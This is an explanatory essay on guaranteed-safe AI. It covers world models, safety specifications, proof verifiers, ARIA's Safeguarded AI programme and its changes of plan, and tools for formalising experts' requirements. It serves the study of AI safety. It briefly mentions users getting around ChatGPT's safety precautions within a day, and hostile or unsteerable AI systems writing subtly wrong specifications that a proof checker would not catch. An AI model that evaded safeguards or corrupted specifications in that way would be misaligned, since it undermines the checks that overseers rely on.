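# The research agenda and technical milestones of guaranteed-safe AI

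## What does guaranteed-safe AI require, and which parts are missing?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals under which developers deploy an AI system only if they can supply a mathematical argument, which others can check, that the system will stay within stated safety limits. The argument is quantitative and typically puts an upper limit on the probability of some defined harm. It holds only relative to an explicit mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper brings together several research agendas that already shared this architecture, and traces the separation of its parts back to a problem-solving program of 1961.

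Guaranteed-safe AI is motivated by dissatisfaction with testing, the main way developers check the most capable AI models before release. Tests can reveal failures, but passing them doesn't show that a model is safe on inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which its developer evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safety precautions within a day. Conditions also change after deployment. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely and then meet drivers who have learned to behave more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

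### The three components

In this framework, a world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. For a given output, it gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Without a world model, developers can state requirements only about inputs and outputs, such as that a slightly blurred photograph of a stop sign must still get the label "stop sign". But most harms that people care about are later effects of those outputs. The model must cover every effect that bears on the safety requirement, but it need not cover the whole world. Where it simplifies, it should preferably include too many possibilities rather than too few.

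The term "world model" has a second and now more common sense. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) uses it for an internal representation of the world that an AI system relies on to anticipate change. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, explained in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the GS AI world model is best thought of as separate from the AI system. It is used to judge the system, which may have a quite different internal model of the world or none. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a policy brief on simulated environments, highlights the question of whether a simulation matches physical reality closely enough to guide a real decision, and the same question applies to every GS AI guarantee.

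A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often with a maximum probability of violation. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme on this agenda, gives an example that requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller leads to harm for someone who would have escaped harm if the controller had done nothing. A system can satisfy such a specification completely, leaving nothing further to optimise, whereas developers often train AI systems to maximise open-ended scores.

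The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated attacks that exploit the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the procedure would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition of GS AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing, so readers cannot judge how much assurance a system carries from the label alone.

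The paper's appendix defines these parts formally. A policy π, which describes how the AI system acts, maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a violation. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), giving a range if it cannot determine a single value. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible set, such as all values up to 1 in 10,000.

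### An example: a store of energy

Suppose an AI system controls a battery that serves a small grid. Each hour, the battery gains one unit of energy with probability 0.6 and loses one unit with probability 0.4. The operator requires that the probability of the battery ever running empty be at most 1 in 10,000.

The world model here consists of the rule about gains and losses and the starting charge. It also implicitly assumes that each hour is independent of the one before, that the charge never changes by more than one unit in an hour, and that the store never fills up. The two probabilities already include the effects of the controller's decisions. A fuller model would represent the controller, weather and demand separately, so that the developer could replace the controller and repeat the analysis.

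The safety specification is that the risk of running empty must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The verifier is any procedure that establishes, from the rule and the starting charge, whether this limit holds. Simulated runs would not be enough, because a thousand runs could easily show no failure even if the true risk were several times the limit, and because every simulation ends, while the requirement covers all future hours.

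### Two kinds of uncertainty

The figure of 0.6 may be wrong, and there are two ways to represent this uncertainty. The Bayesian way is to use a probability distribution over the possible values. The operator might conclude from past records that the chance of a gain is probably 0.6 but could be 0.58 or 0.62, and assign a probability to each value. The overall risk of running empty is then the average of the risks under each value, weighted by those probabilities.

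Knightian uncertainty is a set of possibilities with no weights. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure. For example, the operator might know only that the chance of a gain lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Philosophers have a developed theory of such states of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes them as a committee in which each member holds one probability function, and the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* defines the upper probability of an event as the least upper bound of the committee's values. A GS AI guarantee applies the 1 in 10,000 limit to this upper probability, so the store must meet it under the least favourable member of the set. Because the formal world model returns a set at every step, the chance of a gain may vary within its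 range from hour to hour.

A Bayesian average can obscure a disastrous possibility by giving it a small weight that is more or less made up. A Knightian set can be so wide that nothing is provable. For example, if the range for the store reaches down to 0.5, no starting charge satisfies the operator, because a store that loses as often as it gains eventually runs empty. Dalrymple therefore wants a single mathematical framework that includes both approaches. Human behaviour is the clearest use for the Knightian part. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to specify a set of things each person might do, without predicting which, and to require the verifier to establish safety for all of them.

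### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is easy

Discovering that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some work, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, an object that lets a simple program confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. Dalrymple builds on this idea, and in particular on certifying algorithms. These return each answer with enough extra information for a second program to check it, and the second program is simple enough for people to understand fully.

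Proofs in formal logic show the same asymmetry on a larger scale. If a proof has 20 lines and there are 100 plausible moves at each line, the search ranges over 100²⁰ sequences, a 1 followed by 40 zeros. The proof checker, a small trusted program, only has to confirm that each of the 20 lines follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, people or AI systems write the proofs and a checker at the core confirms them. For a system that runs indefinitely, like the energy store, the certificate may be a formula that assigns a number to each level of charge. The checker confirms an inequality about the change over a single hour, and a general theorem extends the conclusion to all later hours.

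In GS AI, the verifier includes both the search for a proof and the check of that proof, but only the check has to be trustworthy. Proponents can therefore use powerful AI systems for the search even if nobody understands their inner workings. The checker would reject a wrong proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. For the same reason, they think level 9 suffices for formal proofs, with no need for people to read the proof itself. But the check establishes only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A valid proof would pass even if it assumed that a store gains with probability 0.6 when the real probability is 0.45.

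### What the proponents themselves find difficult

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong verification guarantees impose "a very high burden" even for relatively simple properties of software, because the work takes highly specialised people. AI components make verification harder. Engineers usually prove a large system safe by proving things about its parts, but they can't prove that a neural network recognises pedestrians correctly without a formal definition of "pedestrian", and none exists. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science could do most of the specialists' work without becoming dangerous themselves.

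Specifications are harder to write for more general systems. Engineers routinely write formal requirements for automatic controllers. It is harder to formally specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in edge cases. Measurable proxies for harm also tend to stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against them.

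"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include an estimate of its own error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the system satisfies the specification over n steps supports confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will do so in the real world. The formula is sound, but if ε is one in a thousand, confidence falls to about 90 per cent after 100 steps. That allows a failure risk of almost 1 in 10, far above 1 in 10,000, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε. The second reply is that AI systems able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is weaker than it looks, because such a model might be accurate but unreadable. GS AI prefers models that people can audit, and the paper concedes that accuracy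 and auditability may conflict when modelling human behaviour. The third reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is true, but it only puts GS AI level with other approaches and does not show that an adequate model is achievable.

The paper's fallback is to prove less. Operators can monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple, trusted backup if observations stop fitting the world model. They might do this if the store loses charge far more often than four hours in ten, for example. They can also certify the system for a week at a time instead of for ever. Some tasks need little modelling, and the paper mentions computers that provably admit no one without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

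### The missing work

Beyond such narrow cases, six pieces of work are needed before the framework can provide a usable guarantee. Most of them appear, in various groupings, in Dalrymple's thesis and its May 2026 successor, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*.

1. Tools for eliciting specifications. People who run a power grid know what they fear, but much of that knowledge is tacit or scattered across several parties. If the formal statement misses what they meant (does a store at one unit count as empty?), the verifier proves the wrong thing, and the proof will look as good as a right one.

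2. Tools for building and validating world models. Every guarantee is relative to the model, so an error in the model passes straight through to the guarantee. Engineers can write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For an economy or an ecosystem they would need AI help, and then a way for people to audit what the AI systems wrote and compare it with data.

3. Libraries of reusable model parts. Separate guarantees for a power grid and for an epidemic plan say nothing about the two together, and a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Unless modellers can join parts in a way that preserves what they have proved about each, every new deployment needs a new model and a new proof, and the guarantee lapses whenever a neighbouring system changes.

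4. Methods for proving probability bounds. The energy store is simple enough for pencil and paper. Real systems mix continuous motion, sudden switches, chance and neural networks, and where no method yields a sound bound for such a mixture, developers are left with estimates from simulation, which is the position GS AI set out to leave.

5. AI proof search. A bound may be true and a method may exist, and still there is no guarantee until someone produces the certificate. If that takes scarce specialists months for each system, few systems will ever have one, and a developer who updates the AI system will outrun the proof for the old version.

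6. Fast, trustworthy checkers. Once untrusted AI systems do the searching, a bug in the checker can let a false proof through to deployment. Speed matters too, because the search proceeds by proposing and checking over and over. Ammann points out that today's proof software was built for human users, whereas the programme expects many AI agents to work in parallel on proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. A checker that cannot keep up leaves finished proofs unconfirmed, and an unconfirmed proof from an untrusted source guarantees nothing.

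## In what order do its proponents want the work done?

The six pieces of work depend on one another, sometimes circularly. A proof requires a world model. Designing a good modelling language requires people who have tried to describe real power grids or supply chains and know what they couldn't express, but they need tools before they can try. Proponents of GS AI have therefore started in different places, and the largest funded programme rearranged its plan twice between November 2025 and May 2026.

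### The Open Agency Architecture

The earliest of these plans is by Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he asked how people could use AI to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a new catastrophic risk. He proposed three stages. First, AI systems learn a world model from scientific data and help people state what they want in terms of that model. Second, an AI system uses the model to plan how to achieve what people want. Third, the plan runs in the real world. Dalrymple argued that separating these stages need not weaken a system, citing MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model and that he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

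Many of the new tools belong to the first stage. AI "modellers" write parts of the world model for people to review, much as programmers review each other's code. "Elicitors" help people put their wishes into formal language and look for situations that satisfy every stated wish but people would still hate. A version-control system records each change and who approved it. In the second stage, developers train candidate policies while a verified simulator searches for ways each could fail. A bargaining procedure then picks a policy, and the stakeholders decide whether to deploy it.

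The plan rests on four hypotheses. The first is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough and that they still understand. The second is that they can find a list of features such that avoiding them makes a catastrophe unlikely. The third is that automated checking can become powerful enough soon enough, and the fourth is that developers can train capable agents that work within a time limit. Dalrymple thought that if any of these was false, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

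That is a good reason to put action last, but a team could still spend years on the world model before learning that the checking doesn't scale. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, expected the world model to be "one of the most ambitious scientific projects in human history".

The annex to their post, much of which Dalrymple wrote, contains a roadmap with dates. Small research projects would come first, in 2023, followed by projects inside AI companies. The companies would commit jointly by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would form by 2029. The research projects included a common mathematical language for models, a toy version of the method in a video-game world, and language models trained to write formal models. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* (2023) had the same starting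 point. Most of its projects concerned agenda setting and modelling, and it left model checking and simulation to parallel efforts.

Some readers wanted prototypes before theory. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post expected the plan to fail and argued for minimal prototypes aimed at the main doubts, since it is better to fail early. One of the pair, reviewing the post after two years, thought that Dalrymple had gone straight to large-scale backing without the toy demonstrations, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such agendas more to policymakers. The complaint has force, because a small example, unlike a better modelling language, could help to show whether a planner that must be safe under every member of a Knightian set can still do anything useful.

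### The thesis of 2024

By 2024 Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and his first Safeguarded AI thesis had largely replaced the earlier plan. The thesis centred on a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which people and AI systems build the model and the specification together. Under this workflow, an autonomous AI system may operate only with a verified guarantee. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a particular sceptical claim.

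The first area, scaffolding, was meant to address the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would build a proof language, a proof checker, and a tool for experts who aren't mathematicians to model systems in their field, such as a power grid or an epidemic.

The machine-learning area addressed the objection that, even with such a specification, training an AI system to provably satisfy it would not be economically competitive. The planned demonstration was a learned controller, with proven probability bounds, for a complex system in simulation. The controller had to outperform uncertified ones both in normal operation and in handling adverse events.

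One objection to the applications area was that nobody would use such systems, because mainstream AI would spread through the economy instead. Only an actual deployment by a real organisation would count as an answer.

Dalrymple planned to fund the areas in a different order, with theory first, followed by application requirements, machine learning, the backend (the software that stores models and checks proofs) and finally the human interface. Application work came last in the February 2024 version, but he moved it to second after feedback that the programme was taking too great a risk on whether anyone could apply its results. Under the old order, theorists would have designed a modelling language around their own idea of a power grid, and the grid's operators would have seen it only once it was hard to change. Small early grants would instead pay teams to find out what customers need,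 collect data and design tests.

Those tests also had to exist before the next step, the machine-learning work, because Dalrymple wanted application teams to judge that work by benchmarks from their own fields. The backend came fourth because its builders had to get their requirements from the theorists. The interface depended on both the backend and the AI systems that would help write models.

He also set criteria for the early applications. Scientists had to understand the domain in principle, and it must not be so sensitive to starting conditions that small changes swamp every prediction. The problem had to come in increasing sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current practice, and there had to be an existing controller to compare with. These criteria make the first world models much easier to build, but an early success would be weak evidence that the approach works in domains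 where the science is unsettled.

Dalrymple regarded the sequence as provisional. One of his open questions was how each area could start soonest, perhaps with a rough version of whatever it depended on. The calls for proposals soon departed from the list. The third was for "sociotechnical integration", the study of how groups of people should set acceptable risks, instead of machine learning. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (August 2024) had moved sociotechnical integration from the machine-learning area into scaffolding.

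The demonstrations also had a strategic purpose. Dalrymple modelled the choice between racing ahead and using advanced AI only inside systems with guarantees as a game between the main AI powers. He assumed that people currently expect the safe route to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of the profit of unconstrained AI, which makes cooperation undesirable. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, the game would become a stag hunt, in which cooperating is rational for each player as long as the others cooperate. The model is deliberately simple and its numbers are assumptions, but this reasoning explains why he wanted a valuable deployment in the physical economy as well as a theorem.

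### Two rival starting points

Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), also want AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements, but they start by building systems that find and check proofs. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2023) summarizes their steps in order. Developers first write trustworthy AI systems that can search for proofs and verify them, and then specify the safety properties that every AI should have. Next, they train increasingly powerful neural networks and translate what the networks have learned into more transparent software, using tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Finally, the proof-searching systems from the first step verify the translated software.

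Proponents want to start with code and hardware. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as not driving humanity extinct and point to "unsolved yet easier and very well-specified challenges", including provable cybersecurity and secure critical infrastructure. In the comments on Peter's summary *Provably Safe AI* on the forum LessWrong, someone replying from the authors' side says they chose these targets because they want an absolute foundation of trust, made of proof checking and cryptographic hardware, that would hold even against a very powerful hostile AI.

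In Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), developers start with learned Bayesian models. They train an AI system to assign a probability to each of many possible explanations of the data.

These starting points would lead to very different first steps on the energy store. Dalrymple would begin with a language that can describe the store, the weather and the demand for electricity together. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with the control software and the chip it runs on, and try to prove that no outsider can take them over. Bengio would begin with the records of the store's past charge and train a model to estimate how likely different rules are to have produced them.

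Each order postpones a different difficulty. Proofs about code give definite results early, because the requirement is exact, but they don't address whether the store will run empty. A learned model addresses that question directly, but at first it gives an estimate, where Dalrymple wanted a proof. His own order starts with the modelling problem and produces the fewest results in the first years.

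The August 2024 revision had already moved some way towards Bengio's position. Dalrymple added an objective for AI systems that estimate probabilities relative to a world model. He also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computing, if developers combine them with an adversarial search for the worst case. This lowered the entry requirement for the machine-learning area from level 9 to level 7 on the scale of verifiers described earlier.

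### The changes of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning area to a single dedicated team in one secure institution, but cancelled the plan. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November. For a year, every new frontier model (the most capable general models of the day) had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by the nonprofit METR were consistent with this. He now expected such models to acquire many of the needed skills by default, which made a specialised team much less valuable. Shortly before applications closed, he mentioned to colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped immediately, and they decided to do so.

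The £18m set aside for the team went to tooling. The tools had been meant for controlling cyber-physical systems, in which software runs a physical process such as a power grid, but Dalrymple now wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of interacting AI agents as well. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

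ARIA made a second cut in 2026, dropping the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications but letting the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. It also shifted the applications area towards cybersecurity. Around the same time, Ammann took over as programme director and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

ARIA made the second cut for a different reason. The cyber-physical projects were meant to demonstrate a form of deployment much less risky than the open-ended chat services through which companies offer their models. That plan depended on the possibility that the most dangerous general models would never become openly available, which ARIA concluded events had ruled out. If anyone can obtain such a model, a safer form of deployment protects only the people who choose to use it. Attackers will use the open model instead, so hardening their likely targets becomes more urgent.

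In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann turned both decisions into a plan. She gave the further reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she made the resilience of society the new aim. The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications. ARIA's label "TA2" refers to applications in this thesis, but it meant machine learning in the 2024 one. Cybersecurity is the first application, and concurrent software, hardware, embedded systems and cyber-physical control are to follow as the tools mature.

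### What the new order gains

The gain is clearest in the world model. For a firewall, most of what the model has to cover is a programming language, a processor and a network protocol, all of which people designed and documented. The specification can state exactly which traffic may pass. Mistakes also show up quickly, and Dalrymple gave this faster feedback as one of his reasons.

There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle then was that the effort of proof scaled poorly with system size, and Ammann expects AI to change this. The agenda already included the idea. In their 2023 annex, Kolly and Segerie called the scaling of verified software a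 "natural intermediary step", and Tegmark and Omohundro had put the same kind of problem first. After 2025, ARIA's order looks much more like theirs.

The case for cancelling the machine-learning team is strong for its work on formal models and proofs but weaker for its work on controllers. METR's evidence concerns the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and formal models and proofs are similar enough to code that progress on software should carry over to them. The team also had to produce controllers that perform well and come with a certified backup for when verification fails. A better coding model can help write the training program, but someone still has to train a controller for a particular grid, prove its bounds and make it outperform the existing method. In the 2026 thesis, such controllers are one possible later application, and no team is assigned to produce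 them first.

The change also affects whom the programme has to trust. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work done under strict security, with a board to decide what could be released, because the same advances could help people misuse AI. ARIA now relies on general models that other companies build, and Dalrymple hopes those companies will use the open-source toolkit to train their next models. If such a model wrote a subtly wrong specification, the proof checker would not catch it. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

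### What it postpones

A verified firewall would leave the sceptical claims of 2024 mostly untested. The first was about specifying safety in the real world, and a rule about network traffic avoids that problem because it needs no definition of harm to a person and no set of things that people might do. The rule doesn't necessarily need a probability, since a program either obeys it on all inputs or fails on some. The firewall would not test the claim about competitive training if it contained no learned controller. It would partly test the claim about adoption, because an organisation would have to install and maintain it, but it would compete with ordinary firewalls, not mainstream AI.

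The early work on requirements may also lose some of its value. ARIA moved application teams earlier in the schedule so that their needs would shape the tools, and one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. But the first demanding users of the finished tools will be engineers who verify security software, and they rarely need to model uncertain demand or late deliveries. The theory work reduces this risk somewhat, since Ammann still wants one language that covers continuous change, chance and both kinds of uncertainty. However, nobody will know whether that language suits supply chains until someone uses it to model one.

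The programme no longer depends on an agreement among the AI powers. Dalrymple had hoped that a profitable and provably safe deployment would change what governments and companies believed about the safe route, and so make cooperation rational, as in a stag hunt. Ammann still hopes to shift what experts think is achievable. Not relying on an agreement is probably realistic, but success would then make some systems harder to attack without giving anyone a new reason to hold back an AI system that has no guarantee.

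Ammann still plans to leave the physical applications for a later stage. She describes a progression from deterministic systems to probabilistic ones, and then to models with imprecise probabilities, where the original problem begins. The programme ends in 2027, and in May 2026 she had not decided whether to open another call for applications that year. She expects the most consequential uses to come from other people after it ends.

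## How can experts' safety requirements be turned into formal specifications?

Specification elicitation means turning an expert's informal safety requirement into a formal statement that the expert would endorse. Engineers who verify a firewall can start from the published standard for a network protocol, but the operator of an energy store may have only the sentence "the store must not run empty" and memories of nights when it nearly did.

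An analyst first interviews the expert or reads documents such as a list of known hazards, then rewrites each requirement as a structured statement with a fixed place for each detail. Software or a language model translates the statement into logic. The expert reviews example runs of the system that the formal draft permits or forbids and points out any that are misclassified, and the analyst revises the draft. Finally, someone who didn't write the specification audits it.

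### What "must not run empty" leaves open

Suppose the operator accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000. The analyst has to ask what period that covers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is strict, but the same limit per hour allows about a 58 per cent chance of at least one failure over the 8,760 hours of a year, assuming failures in different hours are independent.

The number itself is hard to judge, so an analyst can help by converting it into terms familiar to the operator. With a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, a company that owns 500 such stores should expect one of them to run empty about once every 20 years.

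Then there is the question of cause. Let x(t) be the charge in hour t with the AI controller running, and let y(t) be the charge in the same weather, with the same demand, if the controller had done nothing. Here are two formal readings of the requirement:

- Any cause: a run fails if x(t) = 0 in some hour from 1 to 8,760.
- Controller's fault: a run fails if x(t) = 0 in some hour from 1 to 8,760 and y(t) > 0 in all of them.

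In both cases, the probability of a failing run must be at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose a run starts with three units of charge, the wind drops, and customers draw one unit an hour, so the charge goes 3, 2, 1, 0. The same would have happened without the controller. The run therefore fails under the any-cause reading but passes under the controller's-fault reading.

Even that verdict depends on what "doing nothing" means. The example assumes it means leaving every switch as it was, but it could also mean disconnecting the store. A disconnected store keeps its three units, so y(t) never reaches zero and the same run becomes the controller's fault.

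Dalrymple's 2024 example of a specification compared the controller with doing nothing, and Ammann still lists a bound of this kind among the specifications that the programme's language should express. Such a bound suits a regulator who wants to know that the controller makes nothing worse. It is a poor requirement for an operator who bought the controller to keep the power on, because a controller that does nothing satisfies it. The analyst also has to decide whether the failures a controller prevents may offset those it causes. If the controller prevents 30 failures in 10,000 possible years and causes 20 others, its net effect is good, but under the controller's-fault reading, all 20 count, which is twenty times the limit.

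The choice of reading also determines what the world model must contain. The rule that the store gains a unit with probability 0.6 is enough for the any-cause reading. For the other reading, the modeller has to represent two stores in the same weather, one with the controller and one without.

### Structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is an open-source program that lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold at which times. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added probabilities to FRETISH. A sentence now has up to seven fields: the mode of operation, a triggering condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, a timing and the required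 response. The any-cause reading becomes "Store shall with probability >= 0.9999 for 8760 hours satisfy charge_above_zero". FRETISH has no field for a comparison with doing nothing, so for the other reading the analyst would have to build the comparison into the model and name the result so that the sentence can refer to it.

The meaning of a requirement can depend on where the probability appears in the sentence. Take the requirement that if the charge falls below five units, the controller must, with probability at least 0.99, start recharging within two hours. If the probability came first, it would cover the whole sentence. Then if the charge fell below five in only one run out of 200, the requirement would hold in 99.5 per cent of runs even if the controller never recharged, because a run in which the charge stays high can't break it. Mavridou and colleagues avoided this by putting the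 probability after the condition, where it applies each time the charge falls below five.

They also tested their translation of each of the 560 sentence patterns. They generated small random models and compared the formula's result with that of a separate program that works out the intended meaning path by path. The tests showed that the formula imposed no constraint when a mode of operation never ended, a mistake they say a person could easily miss.

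FRETISH could express 334 of 391 requirements collected from research papers, a public benchmark and an industrial case. Most of the 57 failures involved kinds of timing that the older FRET couldn't handle either, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". This is good coverage, but the people who wrote the FRETISH sentences had also built the tool.

The industrial case covered 21 requirements for the perception system of an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. The team could express all of them in FRETISH, but needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to confirm that the formulas meant what their industrial partner intended, even though the partner already knew formal logic. The partner said that novices can't rely on intuition to use conditions and modes, and need to understand the semantics. Even so, one published requirement specifies a probability greater than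 "0.99%" in English, while its formal version has 0.9999. The mistake is probably in the English, and a proof checker wouldn't catch it because it doesn't compare the English with the formula.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements that three of them, with other colleagues, had earlier derived from an analysis of hazards, such as the user moving into the robot's path. Two researchers formalised them over ten weeks, and an expert on the dressing task and an expert on FRET checked every result. Clarifying vague requirements took about 10 hours of discussion with the dressing expert.

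The researchers ended with 117 distinct formal requirements. They split original requirements that contained several duties, and found that others demanded the same behaviour although they came from different hazards. They kept the link from each formula back to its hazards. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) also identify this traceability as a strength of FRET in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, after four case studies of their own. Traceability matters because a requirement can lose some of its meaning when it is turned into a formula. For example, two of the dressing requirements got identical formulas, although one required the robot to listen for the user's speech while it was talking and the other required it to stop talking when the user spoke.

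Writing requirements in FRET forces people to notice that vague words like "timely" need numbers, but FRET doesn't supply the numbers. These came from the dressing expert's experience in the laboratory. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

The collision requirement also shows that a carefully written formula can still fail to express what was intended. Whenever a collision threatens, the formula requires the probability of "collision detected" at that same moment to be at least 0.9. But at any one moment the robot either has detected the collision or hasn't, so under the standard rules of this logic the probability is 1 or 0. The formula therefore requires detection every time, and would still do so if 0.9 were replaced with 0.5. Mavridou and colleagues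 had rejected placing the probability elsewhere in the formula because it has this same effect, but the timing word "immediately" reintroduces it. Requiring detection at the next time step instead would make the threshold matter.

### Language models as drafters

Language models can write the logic directly, though often incorrectly. AI4FM, a research group at Loyola University Chicago, tested 30 of them on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language used mainly for concurrent and distributed systems. At best, 26.6 per cent of the drafts were valid TLA+, and 8.6 per cent were also correct in meaning.

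Recent models do much better on small programming tasks. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2026 on Verina, a set of 189 tasks in which a model reads a description of a function and writes a precondition (what the inputs must satisfy) and a postcondition (what the output must satisfy) in Lean. The models got between 59.3 and 63.5 per cent right at the first attempt, and between 40.7 and 51.9 per cent on the 81 harder tasks. The two benchmarks differ in language, tasks and models, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure progress. But the models still failed more than a third of the time on short, self-contained functions, so a specification they draft needs checking before anyone proves a controller safe against it.

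Drafting a formal specification is easier when people have already written the requirement down. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which several AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a specialised formal language, and a verified compiler then produces the program that reads the data. 3DGen has handled 20 standard network formats. This task is close to what ARIA's proposed firewall needs, and starting from written standards largely removes the need to interview experts.

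For knowledge that hasn't been written down yet, Mavridou and colleagues suggest structured English as a middle step between the language model and the logic. The model would write a FRETISH sentence, which the expert can read, and fixed rules would translate it into logic. An error by the model would then appear in a sentence about charge and hours, where an operator might spot it.

### Showing the expert examples

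Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable. He points out that only the person whose intention a specification records can say with authority whether it is correct. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would expect 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed because the number is repeated. Few people would think to say in advance which they meant, but anyone can choose between the two results.

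TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, makes use of this. It generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they behave differently, and turns those into tests. The user marks each test as right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answers. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it, and reported less mental effort. However, the study used benchmark problems and measured whether people could tell good code from bad. It did not test whether a safety engineer ends up with the right specification.

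The same method would work on the store. The analyst would search for a run on which the two interpretations of the requirement disagree, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 in still weather, and ask the operator whether it counts as a failure. The answer would rule out one interpretation without the operator having to look at a formula.

Comparing the drafts reveals only where they disagree. For example, the inverter, which converts the store's current for the grid, might shut down below two units, so that the lights go out well before the charge reaches zero. If every draft counts only zero as empty, the drafts agree on every run and the comparison misses the problem. Examples also can't settle the probability, because the operator can say whether a particular run is acceptable, but no single run shows a risk of 1 in 10,000.

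Asking questions in words might reveal more of what experts require. Allaham and colleagues tested this with an agent that could ask a simulated developer up to three, or up to ten, questions about each Verina task. The agent then wrote a clearer description for the model that drafted the specification. The change in the share of correct specifications ranged from −4.2 to +6.3 percentage points, depending on the models. The best combination of models reached 65.6 per cent. With up to three questions, it corrected 24 specifications but spoiled 12 that had been right, so even this gain was not statistically conclusive.

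Most of the decline was in the postconditions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played every role and could ask up to ten questions, the number of tasks on which the postcondition accepted only correct outputs fell by 19, and the number on which it accepted every correct output fell by 15. A plausible explanation is that a more detailed description gives the drafting model more to express and so more to get wrong. If so, better interview answers would help only if the added detail were translated accurately into logic.

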